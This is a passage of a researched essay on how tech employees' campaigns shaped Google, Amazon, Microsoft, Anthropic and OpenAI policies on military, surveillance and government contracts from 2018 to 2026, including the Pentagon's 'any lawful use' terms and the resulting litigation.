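The Pentagon canceled JEDI in 2021 and replaced it with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, worth up to $9 billion. In December 2022 it chose Google as one of four suppliers, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The wording of Google's principles had not changed since 2018. If they were a reason to doubt JEDI, they were a similar reason to doubt its replacement, which also offered the armed forces general computing and storage. In Google's defense, JEDI was to have a single winner, and a company that shares the work with three others can more easily decline a particular task.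 Even so, the more likely explanation for Google's change of course is that its managers now wanted the business more and feared their staff less.

The next dispute over the principles concerned Israel. Under a wider contract called Project Nimbus, Google supplied cloud computing and AI services directly to the Israeli defense ministry. On May 16, 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 percent of the lab, signed a letter arguing that any involvement with militaries and weapons makers went against the principles. They asked DeepMind's leaders to find out whether militaries and weapons manufacturers were using Google's cloud, cut off military users, and create a body to keep them out in future.

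Four people told TIME that Google had done none of this by August. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, answered at a June staff meeting that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms of service legally bound its cloud customers. Google told TIME that it complied with its principles and that Nimbus was not aimed at military work relevant to weapons. One signer complained that the company's statement was "so specifically unspecific" that nobody knew what it meant.

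In the letter, employees pressured Google by quoting its own words back at it, as the theory of moral entrapment predicts critics will. The letter failed because Google could answer every point without admitting a breach. The employees read the principles as a promise to stay out of war, but the wording supported their managers, who read them as a promise not to build weapons.

### The 2025 revision

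On February 4, 2025, Google replaced its list of applications it would not pursue with a section on "responsible development and deployment." Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote in a blog post that the technology had "evolved rapidly" since 2018 and that the principles needed updating, as Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) reported.

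| | 2018 principles | 2025 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people | No ban |
| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | No ban |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes them | Oversight and due diligence "to align with" them |
| Weighing benefits against risks | Required, in addition to the bans | Required, but without the bans |

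In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), Hassabis gave two reasons for the shift. Large language models had become widely available, from Chinese companies and as open-source software, so a few firms could no longer withhold them. He also said that "Western democratic values are under threat", which he thought obliged Google to help where it was uniquely capable, for example in defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological attacks. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though he said some countries were building them. He said Google had the right committees and senior people to make the difficult decisions.

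In April, Hassabis told Perrigo in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025) that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental test had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh harms. Google did apply that test in 2018, but it also had separate bans, so weapons were off limits however large the benefits looked. Turner argued that Hassabis could not announce the removal of the bans and also say that nothing had changed. Turner had made the same objection in an internal channel, where many colleagues expressed disappointment.

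Hassabis's examples do not explain the deletion either. The 2018 principles already listed cybersecurity as an area where Google would keep working with the military, and nothing in them prevented it from helping to defend against biological attacks. The spread of capable models is a more serious argument, since a refusal achieves less when the customer can buy something similar elsewhere. But that also means a democracy's armed forces would have lost little if Google had kept its ban.

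A better argument for the change, which Hassabis stopped short of making, would be that democracies need AI in their weapons and that a company able to supply it should. Many people believe this, and if they are right, the 2018 ban was a mistake from the beginning.

### Whether the ban ever constrained Google

Google's conduct did change, so its promise was more than symbolic, even though the principles look weak on the five tests. It gave up Maven, which its own sales staff expected to grow into a business of $250 million a year. It also publicly cited the principles as one reason for leaving the JEDI competition, and Nolan reports that the revolt left it wary of other projects for the US defense industry.

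Much of that restraint came from the revolt itself and would probably have happened whatever principles Google had published. The principles most constrained AI designed specifically for weapons, and Google seems to have followed them there while they were in effect. TIME's reporting on Nimbus describes general cloud and AI services rather than a weapon that Google built. From the start, the principles did very little to limit general-purpose services sold to a military. Employees who had signed a petition against "the business of war" may reasonably have thought they had won broader limits, but the principles did not contain them.

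The ban was narrow but real, and Google withdrew it in 2025. The company's broader reluctance to seek large Pentagon contracts had ended by December 2022 at the latest, four and a half years after the principles appeared. Withdrawing the ban removed an obstacle that was about to matter more, because language models were becoming useful to armies as general tools. Fourteen months later, Google signed its classified contract with the Pentagon for "any lawful" purpose. If the 2018 list had still applied, Google would have had to explain how it could accept that term while ruling out weapons.

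Employees had lost leverage in the meantime. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened technology workers and that Google had made organizing harder by closing internal mailing lists. When their leverage was greatest, employees had gotten Google to end one contract and publish a list of limits. They had not won a seat on the review, a right to refuse work or a say in later changes, which would have helped them once their leverage declined.

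The July 2018 pledge still carries the signatures of DeepMind and its founders, even though Google deleted its principles. Turner thinks the 2025 revision and the 2026 contract both appear to violate the pledge. He sees three honest options for signers who work at Google: explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, explain why they no longer hold to it, or quit.

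## What did other technology worker campaigns win between 2018 and 2025?

Between 2018 and 2025, employees of Google, Amazon and Microsoft also campaigned over harassment claims, censorship, climate change, policing, immigration enforcement, and sales to the American and Israeli militaries. They won most reliably on their own employment contracts. When they objected to a product, the company usually conceded only if journalists, politicians or mass protests were also pressing it, and it often conceded less than they had asked for. In three cases, the companies kept government contracts that employees wanted them to drop.

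### Google's staff win the right to sue

In October 2018 the New York Times reported that Google had given Andy Rubin, a senior executive, a $90 million exit package after finding an accusation of sexual misconduct against him credible. More than 20,000 employees walked out. Their demands included an end to forced arbitration, a contract term that sends an employee's complaint to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

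A week after the walkout, Google dropped mandatory arbitration for claims of sexual harassment and assault, as Conger and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Overhauls Sexual Misconduct Policy After Employee Walkout*. In December, the organizers demanded that Google drop it for every work dispute, including discrimination (Business Insider's *Google is ditching its mandatory arbitration policy after mass protest* quotes their letter). In February 2019, Google agreed to do so starting March 21, and also stopped requiring employees to waive the right to bring class actions, according to ABA Journal's *Google ends mandatory arbitration of workplace disputes*. The change did not cover the other companies owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, as Meyer (2019) pointed out.

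Google's November concession followed similar moves by Microsoft, which dropped arbitration for harassment claims in 2017, and Uber, which did so in May 2018. The February extension to other workplace disputes is better evidence of what the staff achieved, because the scandal in the newspapers was about harassment and few people outside Google were asking about its other disputes.

Employees can check that Google ended forced arbitration by reading their contracts, and they can enforce the change by suing. Google can no longer fully reverse it, because in 2022 Congress gave employees with sexual harassment or assault claims the right to go to court whatever their contracts say. For other disputes, Google could still put forced arbitration into new contracts. Like health insurance for same-sex partners, the change did not require Google to give up any product or customer.

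### Projects that ended without a promise

Google's staff also wanted the company to drop Dragonfly, its censored search engine for China, which the press revealed in August 2018. About 1,400 of them signed a letter that month asking for more openness about the ethics of such projects, but a much smaller group did more to set Dragonfly back.

Dragonfly's engineers studied searches that people in China had typed into 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned, to learn which results China's censors would block. They compiled a list of thousands of banned websites. Google's rules required its privacy staff to review any analysis of people's searches, but nobody had told them about this one. They found out from the press and confronted the executives in charge, and Google then barred the engineers from the data. The engineers switched to searches by Chinese speakers in places like Malaysia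 and the United States, which were too different to make the results accurate. *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* (2018), in The Intercept, cites sources who said that losing the data had stopped progress. Google moved several groups of engineers to other work.

Unlike the petitioners, the privacy team had a recognized role in approving the work and a written rule that the project had broken, but it learned of the violation only through a leak.

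Google never promised to stay out of Chinese search. In December 2018 Pichai told Congress only that it had no plans to launch a search product in China "right now". In July 2019 Karan Bhatia, a Google vice president, told a Senate hearing that the company had "terminated" the Dragonfly project, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019). Asked whether that ruled out a censored search app in future, a spokesperson repeated that Google had no plans for one (BuzzFeed News' *A Google VP Told The US Senate The Company Has “Terminated” The Chinese Search App Dragonfly*). By then Google had other reasons to stop, including President Trump's recent pledge to investigate its "treasonous" links to China (TechNode, 2019).

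Staff pressure can also end a project that might have restrained the company. On March 26, 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outside experts, who would meet four times that year to discuss problems arising under its AI principles, such as facial recognition. Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions (Walker 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*). One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On April 1, a group of employees called for her removal because of views they described as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Fortune 2019). Nearly 2,500 people signed the call, according to The Week's *Why Google has dropped its AI ethics board*.

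On April 4 Google dissolved the whole council, although employees had asked it to remove only one member. Bryson (2019), a computer scientist who was due to serve on it, described the other members as likely to be forceful and critical, but willing to change their minds when they learned something new. The council would have given outsiders a formal view of how Google applied its principles. Without it, reviewing how the principles were applied was left to people who answered to management. The loss is easy to overstate, however, because Google had picked the members and could have ignored their advice.

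### Amazon's Climate Pledge

Amazon employees began their climate campaign with a shareholder resolution in December 2018, and in April 2019 more than 8,000 signed an open letter to Jeff Bezos, then chief executive. They asked Amazon to halve its carbon emissions by 2030, reach zero by 2050, and stop making custom products for fossil fuel companies, according to GeekWire. The board replied that Amazon was already dealing with the problem, and shareholders voted the resolution down. By September the group had raised its main demand to net zero by 2030 and called a walkout, the first at Amazon's headquarters in the company's 25 years (Fortune (2019)).

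The day before the walkout, Bezos announced the Climate Pledge. He said Amazon would reach net-zero emissions by 2040, buy 100,000 electric delivery vehicles and put $100 million into reforestation. Good Morning America reported that the organizers praised the pledge but said it wasn't enough, because Amazon would keep helping oil and gas companies find and extract fuel.

The reason for the pledge is disputed. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, the group behind the campaign, says on its website that the walkout led to it. In a sustainability report published in July 2026, Amazon traces it to a planning meeting in 2015. Both could be true. Amazon may have been considering a net-zero goal for years, but it announced the pledge the day before the walkout, so employee pressure probably determined the timing.

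Amazon's emissions have since grown, reaching 80.85 million metric tons in 2025, up 16 percent in a year and 58 percent since 2019, according to Trellis' *Amazon stays ‘stubborn’ on net-zero pledge*. Amazon prefers to measure emissions per dollar of revenue, which have fallen 38 percent since 2019 because revenue grew 156 percent. But emissions per dollar rose in 2025, for the first time since the company began tracking them. Amazon's sustainability chief expects total emissions to keep rising for years because of new data centers, McDonnell (2026) reported in *Amazon’s rising carbon footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says*.

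Amazon's pledge doesn't look like a promise made purely for show. The company had 52,700 electric vans on the road by the end of 2025, more than half of what it promised. It says it has matched all its electricity use with renewable sources for three years in a row, and that it expected emissions to rise before they fell. The pledge's weakness is that it sets no emissions limit for any year before 2040, so Amazon can't break it before then, however much it emits. The April letter would have set a limit of half the 2019 level, or about 26 million tons, which is less than a third of what Amazon emitted in 2025.

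### Amazon's halt on police face matching

In 2018 Amazon employees publicly asked Bezos to stop selling Rekognition, its image analysis software, to the police. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a coalition of 70 organizations and some shareholders had already asked for the same thing. The ACLU had run a test in which the software matched 28 members of Congress to criminal mug shots. Privacy SOS reported at the time that Amazon was still selling the software.

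Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition software on June 10, 2020, a little over two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd and two days after IBM said it would leave the facial recognition business. Amazon hoped Congress would use the time to write rules, Fortune (2020) reported. In May 2021 it extended the moratorium until further notice (Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021)). Employees may have helped make the issue familiar inside the company. But their requests had produced nothing in two years, so Amazon was probably responding to the protests over Floyd's death and IBM's example.

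Amazon's moratorium on police use of its facial recognition technology is still in force, but it is narrower than it first sounded. The June 2020 announcement halted "police use", with exceptions for organizations that look for trafficking victims and missing children. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of Amazon's terms of service and found that, from June 26 onward, they limit the halt to criminal investigations. In January 2024 reporters found that the FBI was using Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis software. Amazon replied that the software has many functions unrelated to faces and that nothing suggested a breach of the moratorium. It didn't answer directly when asked whether the moratorium covered federal agencies at all.

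The 2026 terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, suggest why. The moratorium applies to "police departments", but a separate clause sets conditions for "law enforcement agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations, such as training staff and disclosing the use to the public. Those conditions would have little purpose if no such agency could use the feature. The most likely reading is that the moratorium bars city police departments but may not bar the FBI.

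Few outsiders could tell if Amazon broke even this narrow promise. Charles Forrest, a former employee, accused the company in a UK lawsuit of breaking it by selling Rekognition's face matching to British law enforcement. Amazon denies breaking the promise, according to Biometric Update.

### Microsoft cuts off an Israeli intelligence unit

Employees and activists in the group No Azure for Apartheid wanted Microsoft to end its business with the Israeli military. (Azure is Microsoft's cloud service.) After an Associated Press investigation into that business, Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) described Israel's Ministry of Defense as a commercial customer bound by the same terms of service as any other.

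On August 6, 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store and process intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened a review. Later that month, protesters camped at its headquarters and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. On September 25, Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the Israeli defense ministry's cloud storage and AI services.

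Microsoft's concession was to enforce its standard terms, which already prohibited customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Four months earlier, it had found nothing wrong. Microsoft doesn't read what its customers store, so the reviewers worked from its own accounts, documents and messages. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft couldn't access. When a company can't see how customers use its technology, it can honestly report that it found no evidence of misuse, but that report is weak evidence that no misuse occurred.

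The press therefore supplied the proof. The employees' influence is harder to measure. They had protested for months without persuading Microsoft, which dismissed some of them, but Smith acknowledged in his message to staff that many of them cared about the issue.

The decision may have achieved little for the people under surveillance. Unit 8200 appears to have moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch data center within days of the Guardian's story, weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to a passage of the Guardian's report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon did not comment. As at MIT, the work apparently continued elsewhere after the organization under pressure stopped.

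The cutoff covered only certain services, and Microsoft went on providing cybersecurity to Israel. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups asked it to suspend everything that contributed to abuses. In December shareholders rejected a proposal to assess how well its human rights checks worked (The National, 2026). When the inquiry ended in June 2026, Microsoft announced tighter controls on work with national security agencies, including closer oversight of employees who hold foreign security clearances (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel’s use*). It also promised checks before signing national security contracts, periodic reviews of whether customers keep to its terms, and more ways for staff to raise concerns, including anonymous ones (Ynet, *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use*). These measures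 could matter more than the cutoff, since managers might learn of a future breach before a newspaper reports it, though they would still decide what to do about it. In August 2026 the organizers were still calling on Microsoft to cut its ties with the Israeli military (KIRO 7, 2026, *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*).

### The contracts that companies kept

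In November 2018 Microsoft won a $479 million contract to adapt HoloLens, its augmented reality headset, for American soldiers. The Army wanted a device that would make soldiers deadlier by helping them detect and engage an enemy first. In February 2019 a group of Microsoft employees published a letter demanding that the company cancel the contract, stop developing weapons and publish a policy to that effect, and appoint an independent outside board with the power to enforce the policy. The demand for an outside board went further than anything Google's staff had obtained the year before.

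Microsoft refused all three, and in 2021 the Army agreed to a production contract worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. The headset then had problems, including soldiers feeling sick while wearing it. In 2025 Anduril, a weapons maker, took over the program from Microsoft, for reasons that had little to do with the letter.

Protests over immigration enforcement had a similar result. In June 2018, while US border agents were separating migrant children from their parents, more than 100 Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel its cloud contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Chief executive Satya Nadella told staff that Microsoft was not working on any project connected with the separations, and that the contract covered email, calendars and document management. This addressed the most serious concern, but the contract stayed in place. By February 2026, worker groups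 at Google, Microsoft and Amazon were asking for less on immigration. They wanted executives to tell them about contracts with ICE and other agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

**Project Nimbus.** In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion deal to provide cloud services to Israel's government. Hundreds of their employees objected that October, and others protested for years afterward. Google fired dozens of the protesters in 2024, and neither company conceded to the employees' demands.

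The contract helps explain their refusal. Its terms reportedly prevent either company from shutting down its services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*). In October 2025 the Guardian and its Israeli partners also reported, based on leaked documents, that the companies are barred from cutting Israel off even if they object to how it uses their products. The companies reportedly agreed to use a secret code to alert Israel if a foreign court ordered them to hand over its data. Both companies denied evading their legal obligations.

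If the reports are accurate, Google and Amazon gave Israel the kind of binding commitment that employees have almost never won, which suggests the companies can make such commitments when a large customer asks.

The Nimbus contract terms also weaken the answer Google DeepMind's management gave staff in 2024, that cloud customers must obey Google's terms of service. That rule offers little protection if Google has given up the right to cut off a customer who breaks it. Microsoft had sold to the Israeli ministry on its standard terms, so it could disable services in 2025. The Guardian also reported that Microsoft had bid for Nimbus and that rejecting some of Israel's conditions hurt its bid. Employees who want a say over a government contract therefore have to act before the company signs away its right to withdraw, because after that it can give in to them only by breaching the contract.

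### Should employees overrule an elected government?

Nadella answered the HoloLens letter within days. He told CNN that Microsoft had made a principled decision not to "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies" to protect their citizens' freedom.

There is a serious argument against letting employees veto government programs. Voters can remove a government that misuses its army, but they can't remove a few hundred engineers, who are better paid than most citizens and may not share their views. If the staff of every supplier could veto the programs they disliked, an elected government's policies would depend on the consent of whoever built its tools. Employees might also use the veto for causes that today's petitioners oppose, for example by refusing to serve a government that wanted to tax carbon or protect abortion clinics. Refusals can also hurt the government.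 Bloomberg Government's reporters say Google's withdrawal from Project Maven set back the Pentagon's work on military AI.

The HoloLens employees replied that they had not signed up to develop weapons and wanted a say in how their work was used. Many had joined the project when Microsoft was presenting the headset as a tool for architects, surgeons and teachers. Smith had said in 2018 that employees with objections could ask to move to other work. The employees answered that this did not help people who didn't know what their work was for.

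Nadella's objection applies only to the letter's demand that Microsoft as a whole refuse the work, including on behalf of colleagues who were happy to do it. An individual engineer who refuses to build a weapon isn't overruling anybody, because an election gives the government no right to a particular person's labor. Even a company's refusal is not a veto if others can do the job, as Anduril eventually did with the headset. This leaves employees in an awkward position, because a refusal achieves more when their company is harder to replace, but it also comes closer to overruling the voters.

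The objection also covers fewer cases than Nadella's phrase implies. It doesn't apply to Dragonfly, because the Chinese government is not elected. It is weak for Unit 8200, whose targets in Gaza and the West Bank have no vote in Israel's national elections. And voters can't hold a government to account for contracts it keeps secret. The objection is much stronger in the American cases, though it depends on legislators eventually dealing with the question. When Amazon's one-year moratorium on police use ran out, Congress had not passed the rules the company had hoped for.

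Microsoft did not apply the principle itself in 2025, when it withheld services from part of an elected government's military. Smith wrote to staff, "Like every company, we decide what products and services to offer to our customers." The company evidently accepts that a supplier may refuse an elected government, but disagrees with its employees about who at Microsoft should decide. An appeal to democracy doesn't settle that disagreement, because neither the executives nor the employees are elected.

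### The campaigns and the five tests

| Case | What it rules out | Who can enforce it | Who can check it | Cost of withdrawing it | Did conduct change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration, Google | Forced arbitration of employees' disputes | Any employee, in court | Any employee | Barred by law for harassment claims, moderate for the rest | Yes |
| Dragonfly, Google | Nothing, as Google only said it had no plans | Nobody | Staff, through leaks | Renewed protest | Yes, work stopped |
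| Ethics council, Google | Nothing, as it could only advise | Nobody | Readers of a planned summary | Low, gone in nine days | No |
| Climate Pledge, Amazon | Net emissions above zero from 2040 | Nobody | Anyone, from Amazon's yearly figures | Embarrassment | Partly, but emissions rose 58 percent |
| Rekognition, Amazon | Face matching by police departments in criminal cases | Amazon | Staff, mostly | Embarrassment | Yes, within narrow limits |
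| Unit 8200, Microsoft | Mass surveillance of civilians | Microsoft | Sources inside the customer | Protest and press coverage | Yes, but the unit had apparently moved its data |
| HoloLens, Microsoft | No promise | Nobody | Not applicable | None | No, until Anduril took over |
| ICE contract, Microsoft | No promise | Nobody | Not applicable | None | No |
| Nimbus, Google and Amazon | Reportedly, withdrawal by the companies | Israel | Israel | Breach of contract | No |

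## What limits did employees secure in the 2026 Pentagon contracts?

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the US Department of Defense (the Trump administration calls it the Department of War), ordered "any lawful use" terms in every contract for AI services. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had to respond within four months, which makes their cases unusually easy to compare. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon canceled its contracts. OpenAI signed, and three days later it announced tighter wording on surveillance of Americans after an outcry from staff, customers and the press. Google signed in April, after two months of internal campaigning against such a deal, and its employees secured no binding limit on the Pentagon.

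### Anthropic keeps two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than its public ones. For example, they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat those two restrictions as a security risk then, and gave Anthropic a top secret clearance while they were in force, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

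That fall the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. From December, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued mostly from what the model could do, saying that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

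On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses", or he would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He also made a nearly opposite threat, to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

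Negotiations had not quite ended by March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic had little power to enforce the two limits that caused the dispute. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not change a model or switch it off after delivery, so it depended on the Pentagon to honor the contract. Unlike most promises by technology companies, these limits were costly to keep. Anthropic gave a court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

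### Did Anthropic's staff bring about the refusal?

The court's account of the negotiations includes no petition, strike or threat of resignation by Anthropic's employees. All the reasons in it come from the company's leaders, who said that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". On February 27, Amodei wrote his staff a long memo, which leaked to The Information, a technology news site. In it, he attacked the Pentagon and called the safeguards in OpenAI's rival deal "safety theater". But he had already refused to drop the limits, so the memo is weak evidence of whether staff influenced the decision.

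Employees can affect a decision without speaking up if executives expect them to leave. Anthropic had recruited many people through its safety mission, and Amodei must have known that some would quit if he gave way. That may have made the refusal easier, but the leaders' own convictions are enough to explain it. In January, weeks before the ultimatum, Amodei had published a long essay calling for hard limits on these uses.

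Anthropic's refusal probably helped employees at other companies more than Anthropic's own employees helped bring it about. Staff at Google and OpenAI could point to a competitor that had turned the Pentagon down and ask their own executives to keep the same two limits.

### Two courts reach different answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary ruling for the company on March 26, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reported, and ruled for it again in her final judgment on August 27. The law before her concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, and Lin found no real basis for believing that Anthropic would do so. She concluded that the government had violated the First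 Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose any supplier but could not impose these penalties.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case under the other law, from 2018. On April 8 it declined to suspend the designation while the case continued, and on September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic had no remote off switch, but it shaped Claude's behavior when it trained each new version, and the Pentagon would need new versions. The majority also decided that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

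Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it has reversed panel decisions favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

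While the September ruling stands, employees who ask their company to refuse "all lawful use" terms are asking it to risk much more than one contract. If the company refuses, the Pentagon might also order its contractors to remove the company's products from military work. By contrast, Google could leave Project Maven in 2018 and lose only the expected revenue.

### What staff at Google and OpenAI asked for

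Google and OpenAI employees organized together in the last days of February, as Anthropic's deadline approached and passed. By March 10, nearly 900 of them had signed the joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more than 30, including Jeff Dean, also signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that the blacklisting would damage American competitiveness in AI.

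| Document | Date in 2026 | Signatures | What the signers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We Will Not Be Divided" | Late February | Nearly 900 by March 10, from Google and OpenAI | Both companies to refuse domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight |
| Petition to Jeff Dean | Around the end of February | About 250, from Google's AI staff | Dean to fight for similar limits at Google |
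| Court brief | March 9 in California, March 13 in Washington | More than 30, from Google and OpenAI | The courts to side with Anthropic |
| Letter to Sundar Pichai | April 27 | More than 600, then about 1,000 by early May | Google to refuse classified military work |

The joint letter was unusual because its signers wanted OpenAI and Google to hold out together. A petition inside one company can't stop a competitor from accepting what that company refuses. If OpenAI refused and Google accepted, the Pentagon would still get its model and OpenAI would lose the business. The effort failed almost at once, when OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, hours after the government moved against Anthropic.

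### OpenAI changes its contract in three days

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives some of the contract language, as published on February 28 and with additions from March 2. That language allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". Most of its limits refer back to existing law or Pentagon policy.

**Autonomous weapons.** The February language bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own if "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It sets no limit where no such requirement exists, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes can't loosen it. However, the published excerpt gives a date for only one Pentagon directive, in a sentence about testing. Even under today's policy, the Pentagon has not ruled out fully autonomous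 weapons, as The Decoder notes.

**Surveillance.** The February version stated that the system "shall not be used for unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", consistent with a list of existing laws, so monitoring under some constraint would be acceptable. The word "private" left another gap, because American agencies can buy location records, browsing histories and financial data from commercial brokers. Axios' *Scoop* pointed out that the February wording would probably have let the Pentagon use the model to analyze all of these. In a brief for Anthropic's case, two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), argue that existing law does not adequately protect people in the United States from such surveillance. If they are right, a promise to obey the law adds little protection.

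Under the March 2 additions, the system "shall not be intentionally used" to spy on "U.S. persons and nationals" at home. The ban explicitly covers deliberate tracking through purchased personal information. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

The word "intentionally" leaves room for incidental tracking of Americans. In a hypothetical case, an analyst buys a month of phone location records from a border city and asks the model to find everyone who met a foreign suspect. The model has to reconstruct the movements of thousands of Americans, yet the analyst can truthfully say that the target was a foreigner and the Americans were incidental. If the analyst then searches the results for a particular American, the use becomes deliberate, but someone has to notice. The phrase "U.S.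 persons" is also narrower than it sounds, since it legally covers citizens and permanent residents but generally not foreigners in the country on a visa.

Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who criticized Google's wording, said the March language was a significant improvement in its treatment of surveillance, but that it didn't address autonomous weapons and wasn't meant to.

OpenAI relies more on technical control than on contract wording. It runs the models in the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack (the programs that screen requests and responses), and has security-cleared engineers working with the government. It argues that a model in the cloud can't power an autonomous weapon because the weapon would need to carry the model on board. That doesn't seem to follow, since a model in a data center could select targets for a drone to strike.

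The September ruling also makes this control less secure. One of Michael's reasons for excluding Anthropic was its ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights", and OpenAI advertises that it can alter its own guardrails. If the Pentagon and OpenAI fell out over a blocked request, the Pentagon could make the same argument.

### Who moved OpenAI?

OpenAI's staff, customers and press critics all objected over the same weekend, so timing can't separate their effects. Many employees had signed the joint letter. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote on X that he didn't think "this deal was worth it", and his post drew nearly 500,000 views (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store for the first time, which suggests that some ChatGPT users were switching. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to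 answer thousands of questions about the deal on X. On March 2 he admitted in an internal post, which he later published, that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

Altman wrote to his staff before he wrote to the public, which is some evidence that he worried about their reaction. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal. Her resignation is weaker evidence that employee pressure caused the changes, because she apparently resigned only after the company had announced them.

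The changes suggest that outside critics had more influence than staff did. The March language closed the gap for purchased data, which Anthropic had tried to close in its own talks and commentators had criticized. It did not address autonomous weapons, the other half of what the joint letter's signers wanted. Some OpenAI staff and independent analysts also wanted outside lawyers to read the whole contract and report to concerned employees. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention such a review.

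The Pentagon also gave up little by agreeing to the new wording. An official told Axios that it proved the argument "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place." Altman had asked Michael for the change, and Michael had good reason to agree because the Pentagon had just lost one supplier and its deal with another looked shaky. The pressure on OpenAI quickly produced a change that the Pentagon didn't much mind, but it achieved nothing on weapons, where the Pentagon did mind.

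### Google signs for less

In mid-April, Google was reportedly pushing for contract terms that would ban domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to OECD's *Google Negotiates Pentagon Deal for Gemini AI with Safeguards* (2026). Less than two weeks later, it signed a contract that, as quoted by The Jerusalem Post, describes both only as purposes the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for".

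The sentence qualifies even this by adding "without appropriate human oversight and control" after the two uses, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons (including target selection). On one reading, that phrase applies to both uses, so mass surveillance would be allowed under appropriate oversight. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says that "appropriate human oversight" need not put a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire.

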